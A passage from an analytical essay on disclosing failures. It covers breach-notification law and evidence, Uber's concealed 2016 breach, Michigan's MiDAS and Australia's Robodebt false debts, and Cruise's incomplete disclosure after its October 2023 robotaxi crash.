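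In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax Article 33 of the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Companies would have 96 hours to report a breach and would have to report only breaches likely to create a high risk, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). The threshold for telling the authority would then match the one that CMS's *The EU's digital omnibus* gives for telling individuals under Article 34.

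The higher threshold matters more than the extra day. At present the authority receives reports of breaches that companies consider less serious, so it can notice when a company has underestimated a risk. Under the proposal, a company that judged the risk to be moderate would tell neither the authority nor the people affected. The authority could still ask for the company's records, but it would need a reason to do so.

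The EU's own data protection bodies support both changes, saying they would cut paperwork significantly without weakening protection. Authorities receive many trivial reports, and staff who spend less time on them could examine the serious ones more closely. But that benefit depends on companies judging risk honestly, and the proposal removes one way to check whether they do.

EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the 72-hour rule still applies.

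### Did the letters reduce identity theft?

Identity thieves use someone else's personal information to open accounts, borrow money or claim benefits. A person who learns of a breach can block some of this by freezing their credit report, which stops lenders from opening new accounts in their name. If breach letters work, states that require them should see less identity theft than they otherwise would.

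Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti tested this with complaints that victims made to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) between 2002 and 2009. They obtained monthly figures for all fifty states through a freedom of information request and grouped them into half-years. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states with a law to changes in states without one.

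Kesari illustrates the logic with two states. Between 2006 and 2007, complaints fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people in Colorado, which had adopted a law, and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico, which had not. If Colorado's complaints would otherwise have risen by as much as New Mexico's, the law prevented 3.5 + 4.5 = 8 complaints per 100,000 people.

Romanosky and colleagues applied the same reasoning to every state at once, adjusting for income, unemployment, population, credit-freeze laws and complaints about other kinds of fraud. In their published 2011 article, they estimated an average reduction of 6.1%. The working paper's estimate was 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. Stricter laws were no more effective than weaker ones.

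The article describes the 6.1% reduction as a fall in identity theft caused by data breaches, but its outcome measure was all reported identity theft, whatever the cause. It attributes up to 35% of known identity thefts to corporate breaches. At that share, the laws would have had to prevent about 17% of breach-related thefts to reduce the total by 6.1%. If breaches caused a smaller share of thefts, the laws would have had to prevent more than 17% of the breach-related ones.

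Kesari extended the data to 2020 and examined individual provisions of the laws. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a "synthetic" version of that state, an average of states without the provision, weighted to closely match the adopting state's earlier complaint rates. The estimated effect is the difference between the two complaint rates after adoption.

| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
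|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify affected people | −5.55% |
| Notice to the attorney general or another state regulator | −9.58% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Fixed deadline for telling people | −9.32% |
| Right of affected people to sue | −3.40% |
| Notice when encrypted data is exposed | −11.46% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.91% |

The effect of the basic duty is close to the earlier estimate. Requiring a report to a regulator was associated with a larger fall, of 9.58%, perhaps because an attorney general can investigate, seek compensation for consumers and order a company to protect them. Six states also publish the notices online. But every state that required a regulator report also required letters to affected people, so the result doesn't show that regulator reports would work without the letters.

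The rise where states had no low-risk exemption is harder to explain. Kesari suggests that an exemption gives companies a reason to secure their data and investigate breaches properly, because they can avoid sending a damaging letter if they show that the risk is low. Letters about harmless breaches might also prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored, though he finds little evidence for that. An earlier study by Richard Sullivan and Jesse Leigh Maniff, which used data up to 2015 and a different statistical method, found the opposite effects for low-risk exemptions, encryption rules and deadlines. Because two studies of the same laws disagree about these provisions, a legislator should treat the 4.91% as a reason to investigate further, not as a measure of the harm from telling people too much.

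### Did the laws change how companies behave?

Fewer identity thefts could mean that people protected themselves, that companies protected their data better, or both. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found no systematic evidence that the laws had reduced the number of breaches. Whether they do remains an open question, because other research that followed individual firms found fewer breaches afterwards.

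Breaches are hard to count for the same reason that invented citations in court are. A notification law makes companies disclose breaches they would once have kept quiet, so recorded breaches can rise while actual breaches fall.

Fear of losing customers is one supposed reason for companies to improve. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) examined what happened to sales at Home Depot, the American home improvement chain, after criminals stole 56 million of its customers' card numbers. The journalist Brian Krebs revealed the breach on September 2, 2014, apparently before the company knew about it.

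The researchers obtained one large bank's records of debit card transactions at 302 stores for twenty weeks around the disclosure. All the stores belonged to the breached company, so none could serve as an ordinary control group. The researchers instead compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, with the 114 that were farther away. Angry customers near a Lowe's could easily switch, so sales at those stores should have fallen further. The estimated difference was almost exactly zero, and it stayed close to zero at cutoffs from one to six miles.

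With a standard error of 0.09 on a logarithmic scale, the sales estimate is compatible with anything from a 16% relative fall to a 19% rise. The estimate for store visits is more precise and rules out a relative fall of more than about 5%. If customers left Home Depot at the same rate whether or not a Lowe's was nearby, the comparison would not detect it. Hydari and colleagues cite a study of another retailer whose affected customers spent less for a while, though many moved to a part of the same business that was not involved in the breach.

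They conclude that disclosure laws may be ineffective, but one retailer's sales over twenty weeks are too little evidence for that. Even if customers never leave, a letter can help them cancel a card. If customers stay, disclosure costs a company less than it fears, so the company has less reason to hide a breach but also less reason to prevent one.

### What reported identity theft can measure

These studies seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. Letters could reduce identity theft by prompting people to freeze their credit, even if companies had just as many breaches and lost no sales. That would reconcile most of the results, but not all. Kesari reports that Vaaler and Greenwood found no effect on reported identity theft either, using a method closer to that of Romanosky and colleagues than to his own.

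The FTC data also have limits that no statistical method can remove:

- They count complaints, and many victims never complain. A law that makes people more aware of identity theft could raise the number of complaints while reducing the number of thefts. Romanosky and colleagues tried to adjust for this by counting newspaper articles about identity theft in each state, and their result held.
- A theft may come to light months or years after the breach. In one phone survey, 56% of victims did not know how the thief had obtained their information.
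- Only some state agencies pass their complaints to the FTC, so states differ in how completely the data cover them.
- A national company may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. People in states without a law then benefit too, which makes the law look weaker than it is.

Complaints about identity theft also omit many other harms a breach can cause, such as a woman's former partner finding her new address in leaked records or a man's employer learning of his depression. The data also cannot measure the value of knowing what happened to one's own records when there is nothing left to protect.

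Fraud complaints would be an even less useful measure of the benefits of disclosing AI failures. A patient who learns of a missed tumour may live longer, and someone wrongly refused a loan may get it by reapplying, but neither outcome would appear in a database of fraud complaints.

### What people do with the letter

Most people who receive a breach notice seem to do very little. Romanosky and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by the ChoicePoint breach took up the company's offer of free credit monitoring. They also cite an FTC survey in which 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. Kesari puts the share who accept free protection between 9% and 30%.

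These figures make large effects unlikely. If 30% of recipients protect themselves and the protection stops 60% of the thefts they would have suffered, the letters prevent 18% of breach-related thefts, about the reduction needed to match the 6.1% estimate. If only 9% respond, the letters can't prevent more than 9% unless the company or the banks also act. Some banks replace stolen cards without waiting for the customer, so 18% is possible, but only if these assumptions are close to right.

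Notice fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after receiving too many of them. Suppose a woman has an 80% chance of reading a breach letter if she gets one a year, but only a 20% chance of reading each letter if she gets ten. If nine of the ten concern harmless breaches, those nine make her a quarter as likely to read the important one.

Fatigue may not be the cause of low response rates. People may think that theft is unlikely, or that freezing their credit is too much trouble. The letters may also lack useful information. Romanosky and colleagues cite research showing that very few specified which of the recipient's data had been exposed or how to reach customer support. They also found that the benefit of the laws appeared about a year after adoption and had faded six months later. That would fit fatigue, but the estimates for the different periods were too close together to say much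 about timing.

The law professor Fred Cate argues that when a breach causes real harm, a letter merely shifts the burden of dealing with it to the victim, and when it doesn't, the letter wastes money. His argument is persuasive for a letter that says only "be vigilant", but weaker where the recipient can do something the company can't, such as warning a relative whose address was in the same file.

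Kesari proposes that companies enrol people in protection automatically and let them opt out, so that someone who never opens the letter is still covered. The equivalent for the misread scan would be a letter giving the date of a repeat scan already booked for the patient, who would not have to arrange it.

### The Uber breach

In 2016, Uber had to decide whether to disclose or conceal a data breach while the FTC was already investigating its data security because of an earlier breach in 2014. On November 4, 2016, Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer and a former federal prosecutor, testified to the FTC under oath about how the company protected its data.

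Ten days later, Sullivan learned of another breach. Two hackers had used stolen passwords to reach Uber's private source code, found a key to its cloud storage there, and downloaded records of about 57 million riders and drivers. Most of the records held names, email addresses and phone numbers, which few state laws covered at the time. But they included the licence numbers of about 600,000 American drivers, and state laws required Uber to notify those drivers.

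The hackers demanded at least $100,000. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin in December 2016 through its bug bounty programme, which usually paid outside researchers at most $10,000 for responsibly reporting security flaws. The hackers also signed confidentiality agreements falsely stating that they had not taken or stored any data. When Uber's staff discovered the hackers' real names in January 2017, they had them sign the agreements again with the false statement still included.

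A company that pays a researcher for finding a flaw has had no breach and does not have to notify anyone. By treating the theft as research, Uber's security team could make it appear that no breach had occurred. Sullivan did not tell the Uber lawyers dealing with the FTC about the incident, although Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, knew about it.

Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017 and asked what had happened. Sullivan edited a draft summary to remove the fact that the hackers had taken large amounts of personal data. Uber's new management investigated further, fired Sullivan, and disclosed the breach to the public and the FTC in November 2017, a year after it happened. In 2018 the company paid $148 million to settle with all fifty states and the District of Columbia.

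In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a federal felony and taking steps to hide it from the authorities. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. In May 2023 Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and warned that future defendants in similar cases should expect custody.

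Sullivan's team identified the hackers and got them to promise to delete the data, and no misuse of it has come to light. His defenders reasonably argued that telling the drivers would not have achieved this, but the team could have written to them as well. The two hackers also tried to extort money from Lynda.com, a training website owned by LinkedIn, that December. Prosecutors pointed to this as a consequence of keeping the first theft quiet, though an earlier report to the police might not have stopped it.

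On appeal, Sullivan argued, among other things, that the confidentiality agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. In March 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions, ruling that a company can't authorise access retroactively.

### Did concealment make financial sense?

The inequality for concealment needs one addition here, because the hackers charged for their silence. If C is that payment, concealment pays when

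C + p(L + F) < L, or equivalently p < (L − C) / (L + F).

The $148 million settlement is a rough figure for L + F, the total cost of a breach that is discovered after a company hides it. The true total was higher because the settlement excludes lawsuits and fines abroad. Nobody knows what prompt disclosure would have cost (L), but if it was $30 million, the break-even chance of discovery was about 20%. Including the $100,000 payment hardly changes that percentage.

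Uber would have struggled to keep the chance of discovery below 20%. Suppose ten people knew the truth, including the hackers, and each had a 3% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them revealed it would be 26% in the first year and 46% over two years. On these assumptions, Uber could expect to lose more by concealing the breach than by disclosing it.

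Concealment may have looked better in 2016, when no state had won a breach settlement close to $148 million and many notification laws set far smaller penalties. If Uber had expected F to be $5 million, the break-even chance of discovery would have been about 85%.

Sullivan, who made the decision, also had different incentives from the company. Disclosure would have embarrassed him immediately, days after he had testified about Uber's security, while most of the financial cost of getting caught fell on Uber and its shareholders. His conviction has changed those incentives for other security chiefs, who now know they can be prosecuted.

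Prosecutors charged Sullivan with deceiving a federal agency that was already investigating Uber and with hiding a crime that someone else had committed, not with failing to notify 600,000 drivers. A hospital manager who kept quiet about misread scans would usually not be obstructing a federal investigation or concealing a hacker's felony, so might not face the same threat.

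## False debts and fraud findings by government computers

Uber took a year to tell drivers that it had lost their licence numbers. The governments of Michigan and Australia did write to benefit claimants, often to demand money, but they gave a computer's decision without disclosing that the method behind it was unsound.

Both governments used automated systems that followed human-written rules and learned nothing from data, so most engineers today would not call either one AI. The lesson still applies to machine learning, because a learned model can also repeat one flaw across thousands of cases while each person sees only their own. Machine learning may also make it harder to notify people. An agency that finds a bad rule can search its records for everyone it applied the rule to, but a model's errors may follow no pattern that anyone can describe, and staff would then have to recheck the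 cases one at a time.

### How Michigan's computer found fraud

In October 2013 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. Until August 2015 the software could accuse a claimant of fraud, find against them and start collecting the money without any employee looking at the file. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which heard a lawsuit by five claimants, described a process with four steps:

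1. The software searched claimants' records for discrepancies and flagged the people concerned.
2. It generated a multiple-choice questionnaire for each of them.
3. A logic tree, which is a fixed sequence of if-then rules, turned the answers into a finding. Some answers led automatically to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply within ten days.
4. The software sent out the decision and began collection, which could mean intercepting tax refunds and taking money from wages.

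A discrepancy could easily be innocent. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her income for each week, but her employer reported what she had earned in each week. If she earned $100 one week and $300 the next, she would have reported $200 for both. Her total would be correct, but the weekly figures wouldn't match her employer's, and the software would treat the mismatch as fraud.

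The questionnaire gave people little chance to clear this up. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an early ruling in the same lawsuit, one question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The agency did not tell claimants why the computer had flagged their claims. It put the questionnaires in their online accounts and, the claimants alleged, sent no other alert. MiDAS also reviewed six years of past claims, so some questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to log in.

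The fraud notices were no more informative. In May 2014 the agency produced six documents under four case numbers for a claimant named Lillian Scott. One read, "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information", but did not identify the actions. The agency later argued that she could have worked out the reason from a separate notice stating that she had quit a job, but that notice had a different case number and did not accuse her of lying about why she left. The Michigan Court of Appeals called the fraud notice "plainly deficient" in *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023).

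Michigan law allowed penalties of up to four times the amount for some types of fraud, so a claimant who had received $2,000 in benefits could owe $10,000 in repayment and penalties.

### The state's reviews and the Bauserman settlement

People inside the agency had doubts about MiDAS well before claimants heard of them. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The director at the time switched off the automated findings in August 2015 because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a federal official warned her that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings. She replied that her staff had found no such limit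 in the federal manuals.

By then the system had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state rechecked 22,427 of them and found that the computer had been wrong in 93%. The Michigan Court of Appeals quotes a federal ruling that attributes this review to the state's Auditor General, though the Associated Press (2017) calls it only a state review. The 93% applies only to cases that the computer decided alone. A second batch of about 28,000 cases had some staff involvement, and the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The staff missed many errors but probably caught some, although the two batches may also have differed in other ways.

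In August 2017 the agency announced the results for more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed, although they formally had the right to. WKAR (2017) reports that the agency had reversed about 44,000 of them and was refunding $20.8 million.

Refunds did not cover all of people's losses, and a class action named after one of the claimants, Grant Bauserman, sought damages. Michigan gives people six months to notify the state of this kind of claim. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the six months had started when the agency first took someone's money, which excluded everyone whose first loss came before March 9, 2015. A woman who lost her tax refund in early 2014 had to notify the state by that autumn, a year before the agency switched off the automated findings and more than two years before the public learned of the 93% figure.

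The court ruled in 2022 that the remaining claimants could seek damages, and the state settled for $20 million that October, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024, with payments due by the end of March. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that the agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected. The deadline reduced the number eligible to 8,205, of whom 3,206 filed a claim.

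### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, wanted to recover money from people who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied income figures for longer periods, usually a year. The department divided the year's income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

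Deanna Amato, who later brought the test case against the scheme, worked full-time for half a financial year and then became a student. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes her evidence that the mistake was obvious. The table uses invented amounts for someone in her position, with a benefit of A$450 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400.

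| Per fortnight | First half of the year (working) | Second half (studying) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$450 |
| Benefit the computer would allow | Not applicable | A$150 |

The student correctly reported that she earned nothing while studying. The computer would calculate that she had been overpaid A$300 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$3,900, although she owed nothing. The department would then ask her to disprove the debt. If she could not, perhaps because she had thrown away payslips from five years earlier, the debt would stand.

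According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

### What officials knew and hid

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 included the department's view that the plan needed new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a month later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved the proposal, and Parliament never passed the legislation.

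The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, looked into Robodebt in early 2017. Officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice but said it concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that this explanation was false and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had known it was. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it continued for another two and a half years.

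Claimants who appealed to a tribunal sometimes won. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled in 2017 that averaging income could not prove a debt. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that a government appeal would have led to a public decision at the tribunal's next level. The department didn't appeal. It accepted defeat in the individual cases and kept averaging everyone else's income, so other people with false debts would probably never have heard of the ruling.

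The law firm Clayton Utz later gave Social Services draft advice that the scheme was unlawful. The department never had the advice finalised, and its secretary said she did not learn of it until November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. By then the Solicitor-General had also advised that averaging broke the law, and Amato's case had led the government to admit this.

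The Royal Commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming out, as quoted in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use key admissions the officials had made to investigators.

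### Refunds and two settlements

After stopping the scheme, the government cancelled the debts it had based on averaging and repaid the money. In 2021 it settled a class action for a further A$112 million. The claimants' lawyers negotiated that settlement without many of the documents that the Royal Commission later published. The claimants had already alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, but the documents supported a further claim, misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof, among other things, that a public official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved the settlement on June 23, 2026.

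The second settlement is more than four times the first, which suggests that the missing documents were worth a lot to the people they concerned. Concealment was expensive for the government too. It had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme has cost it more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), but the government incurred most of that cost after the ministers and officials responsible had left those jobs.

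Unlike the first settlement, the second required people to register for a share, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that those who did not would get no compensation. The notices went out by post, email, text message or the government's online inbox. About 116,000 people registered, 34.4% of the class. The New Daily's figure of 125,000 probably includes late registrations. The judge thought the rate neither impressively high nor troublingly low, and noted that many of those entitled to compensation probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy.

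### A decision notice and an error notice

An organisation uses a decision notice to tell someone what it has decided about them and, usually, how to appeal, which leaves the recipient to look for any mistake in their own case. It uses an error notice to tell them it has already found that the decision, or the method behind it, was wrong or is in serious doubt.

Telling people about known errors affects whether they appeal. Suppose a man receives a demand for A$2,000 over income he earned five years ago. Finding the payslips and appealing would cost him A$400 in time and expenses. If he assumes there is a 10% chance that the government is wrong, an appeal would save him A$200 on average, which is less than it costs, so he pays the debt. If the agency tells him that it has found errors in 70% of similar cases, the average saving rises to A$1,400 and he appeals, even though the decision and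 his right to appeal are the same.

Claimants in Michigan were missing the same information. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes one woman, Colvin, who received a letter accusing her of fraud and demanding more than $13,000. She was sure it was a mistake but did not know that thousands of other people were in the same position. A lawyer or journalist who saw a thousand such letters would suspect the computer, but someone who sees only one is more likely to suspect a mistake in their own file.

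Even a letter sent after a review can fall short of an error notice. According to *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*, an earlier ruling in Lillian Scott's case, the agency told her in June 2017 that it had reviewed her case and found "no basis to reconsider" it. The letter gave her another decision, whereas an error notice would have told her how often the system had been wrong, what had made it suspect her and how she could reopen the case. Government Technology reports that state officials refused to explain how or why MiDAS had made false accusations, so such a notice would have been difficult to write.

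### Rights that people must invoke themselves

European law gives people several ways to find out about an automated decision, but they usually have to ask. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can request the data an organisation holds about them. If a computer made a significant decision about them without real human involvement, they can also get "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation normally has one month to reply.

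The EU's highest court strengthened this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula was not enough. If Robodebt had operated in the EU, a student could have asked how the government had calculated her debt, and the answer, "we divided your annual income by 26", would have exposed the error.

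Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. If a company makes such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. If a statute authorises the decision, as it often would for benefits, that statute must include the safeguards, so the protection depends on how well legislators wrote it.

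Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation for some decisions that people make with the help of AI. It has four conditions:

- The deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Systems for critical infrastructure are on the list, but Article 86 excludes them.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similar degree.
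- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the right, and no exception under EU or national law applies.

The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the person asks. Article 86 does not require the deployer to disclose that the system has been failing.

Article 86 would probably not help the people in this section, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by humans, such as MiDAS and Robodebt. It would probably not help the patient with the missed tumour either, because the Act treats diagnostic software as high-risk mainly through the law on medical devices, and Annex III does not list it. Article 86 might, however, cover the emergency triage software in the sepsis case if an EU hospital used it.

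### Can a right on request replace a duty to notify?

There is a good argument for relying on people to request explanations. A duty to notify usually starts when an organisation learns of a failure, which gives it a reason not to look for one. A person can ask for an explanation before anyone admits a failure, and the answer may reveal an error the organisation missed or ignored. Amato did more to end Robodebt by challenging her own debt than the Ombudsman did by investigating the scheme. Requests also make less work for the organisation, which explains only the decisions people ask about, and nobody receives an alarming letter about an error that didn't affect them.

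The Michigan figures are the best evidence against relying on appeals. The agency reversed about 71% of the fraud findings that people had not appealed, roughly 44,000 findings that carried heavy penalties. Defective notices partly explain the lack of appeals, and better ones might have prompted more. But fewer than half of the eligible people filed a claim in Michigan, and about a third registered in Australia, even though both groups stood to receive money from a government that had publicly given up defending its system. People with only a vague suspicion seem unlikely to come forward in greater numbers.

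A request also corrects only one case at a time. Robodebt claimants won at the tribunal, but the government continued the scheme. The Royal Commission recommended that tribunals publish important first-instance decisions, that agencies explain in plain language how they use automation, and that people have a clear way to seek review. None of its 57 recommendations would require an agency that discovers a fault to write to everyone affected. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that later reforms protect individual rights better than they address the deeper causes of such failures.

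With machine learning, requests may reveal even less. A student can see what is wrong with dividing by 26. But if an agency tells her that a model gave her a high fraud score because of her irregular income and frequent changes of address, she can't tell whether the score is wrong, even if the explanation is accurate. The agency could find out by checking how many people with similar scores had committed fraud. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents to authorities would not give her that result either.

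A right that applies only on request can therefore help uncover unknown errors, but it is a poor way to tell people about known ones. An agency that knows its method is unreliable should have to write to everyone it used the method on, whether or not they complained. To stop agencies from avoiding that knowledge, a legislature could require them to recheck a random sample of, say, 200 automated findings every few months and send notices if more than 10% were wrong. If MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time, the first sample would have contained about 186 errors.

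The notice should also pause collection and restart the deadline for appeals. Scott contested her fraud finding in 2018, and the agency told her she was years too late. In 2023, nine years after the original notices, the Court of Appeals gave her thirty days to ask for a review.

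## The Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise ran over a woman in San Francisco. Unlike most of the people Michigan's computer accused of fraud, who could not see what had gone wrong, she knew the taxi had hurt her. But Cruise soon knew much more than she could about why it had happened. The next day the company briefed city, state and federal officials and spoke to many reporters, but it did not volunteer the worst part of the story to any of them.

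The fullest account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM). Cruise filed the firm's report with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). The firm interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

### What the car did

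At about 9:29 p.m. the taxi and a human-driven Nissan crossed an intersection side by side. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against a red light and had paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph, throwing her in front of the taxi, and fled. The taxi braked too late and ran over her at nearly 19 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided her either. But the taxi then stopped for less than a tenth of a second and drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath. An attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before moving. Exponent traced the second movement to a chain of errors:

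1. After a collision, the software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over out of traffic, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit.
2. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used for this choice could see only the woman's raised leg. The software lost track of her position and recorded a hit on the side of the car, not the front.
3. For a side impact, the software's response was to pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but a mistake in its map hid this.
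4. One wheel began turning at a different speed from the others. The software treated this as a fault and stopped the car.

A passer-by could have seen the taxi move, but only Cruise had the data to explain why.

### What Cruise knew by morning

Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the taxi dragged her. Early news stories blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan, so Cruise's managers spent the night trying to correct them. Their 12:53 a.m. press statement did not mention the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel found that the people who wrote it did not yet know about it.

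At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in a staff chat with 77 members that the taxi had driven on after stopping. A colleague asked whether the woman was under the taxi at the time, and he said he believed so. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. meeting where the movement was discussed. By 6:28 a.m. staff had a 45-second video that showed the entire movement.

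Senior leaders met at 6:45 and considered correcting the press statement, but decided against it because they thought editing it would hurt their credibility. For the rest of the morning and into the afternoon, Cruise's communications staff told reporters that the taxi had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. CNBC, ABC News and others published versions of this account. When Forbes asked about the dragging on October 5, Cruise did not reply.

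### What Cruise told officials

Cruise answered to three main regulators: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which is the federal road safety agency; California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the permit for driverless cars; and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides. The table is based on Quinn Emanuel's reconstruction.

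| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on October 3 | When they got the full facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip without the dragging, and a false statement that the taxi stopped at once | October 6, when Forbes quoted a local politician |
| Mayor's adviser, 10:05 a.m. | The 45-second video, over a faulty connection | Unclear; she reportedly noticed the taxi move but did not ask about it |
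| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | The same video, which cut out before the dragging | 1:40 p.m. that day, when Cruise sent the video |
| DMV and highway patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Probably the same video, with glitches; the DMV says it ended at the first stop | Later, from another agency; Cruise sent the video on October 13 |
| CPUC, 12:30 p.m. | A phone call that left out the dragging | October 19, when Cruise sent the video |
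| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The same video, which played properly | During the meeting, because they asked |

Cruise planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. Before the NHTSA meeting, the company's deputy general counsel called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case anyone asked about it. Wood then played the video from his home computer, but the connection kept failing. The NHTSA staff did not see the second movement and did not ask about it. Afterwards someone at Cruise marked the prepared answer "[Not discussed]".

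### How silence came to count as withholding

Cruise's plan to show the video without explaining it depended on a good connection, on officials watching distressing footage to the end, and on someone asking the right question. It worked at the 3:30 meeting, where city officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath and Cruise said yes. But several Cruise employees recalled that some DMV officials had looked away in shock after the Nissan hit the woman. A hospital would make the same mistake if it gave a patient the misread scan without pointing out the tumour.

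By October 16 the DMV and the highway patrol were accusing Cruise of misleading them. One patrol official said Cruise had an "affirmative duty" to tell them things they had not asked about. Eight days later the DMV suspended Cruise's permit because it doubted that the cars could respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians, and because Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement had made it harder to judge their safety. State rules allow a suspension for any "act or omission" that makes testing an unreasonable risk to the public, so the DMV did not have to prove anyone had lied. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video, but called the dispute over it "beside the point" because nobody had told the DMV about the dragging.

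NHTSA's more specific rule required a written report within a day of the crash, including "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal who had not heard about the dragging. His supervisors did not add it to the report, which he filed at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after NHTSA had received the video showing the dragging.

A second report was due within ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues for updates, "in particular, any status on the ped". One replied that there were none, thinking only of the pedestrian's medical condition, and the paralegal filed the same account again. Cruise described the dragging in a blog post on October 24, but left it out of its crash reports to NHTSA until the 30-day report in early November, after GM had pressed for a fuller account.

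### The penalties

The consequences for Cruise came over thirteen months:

- On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended the permit. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere.
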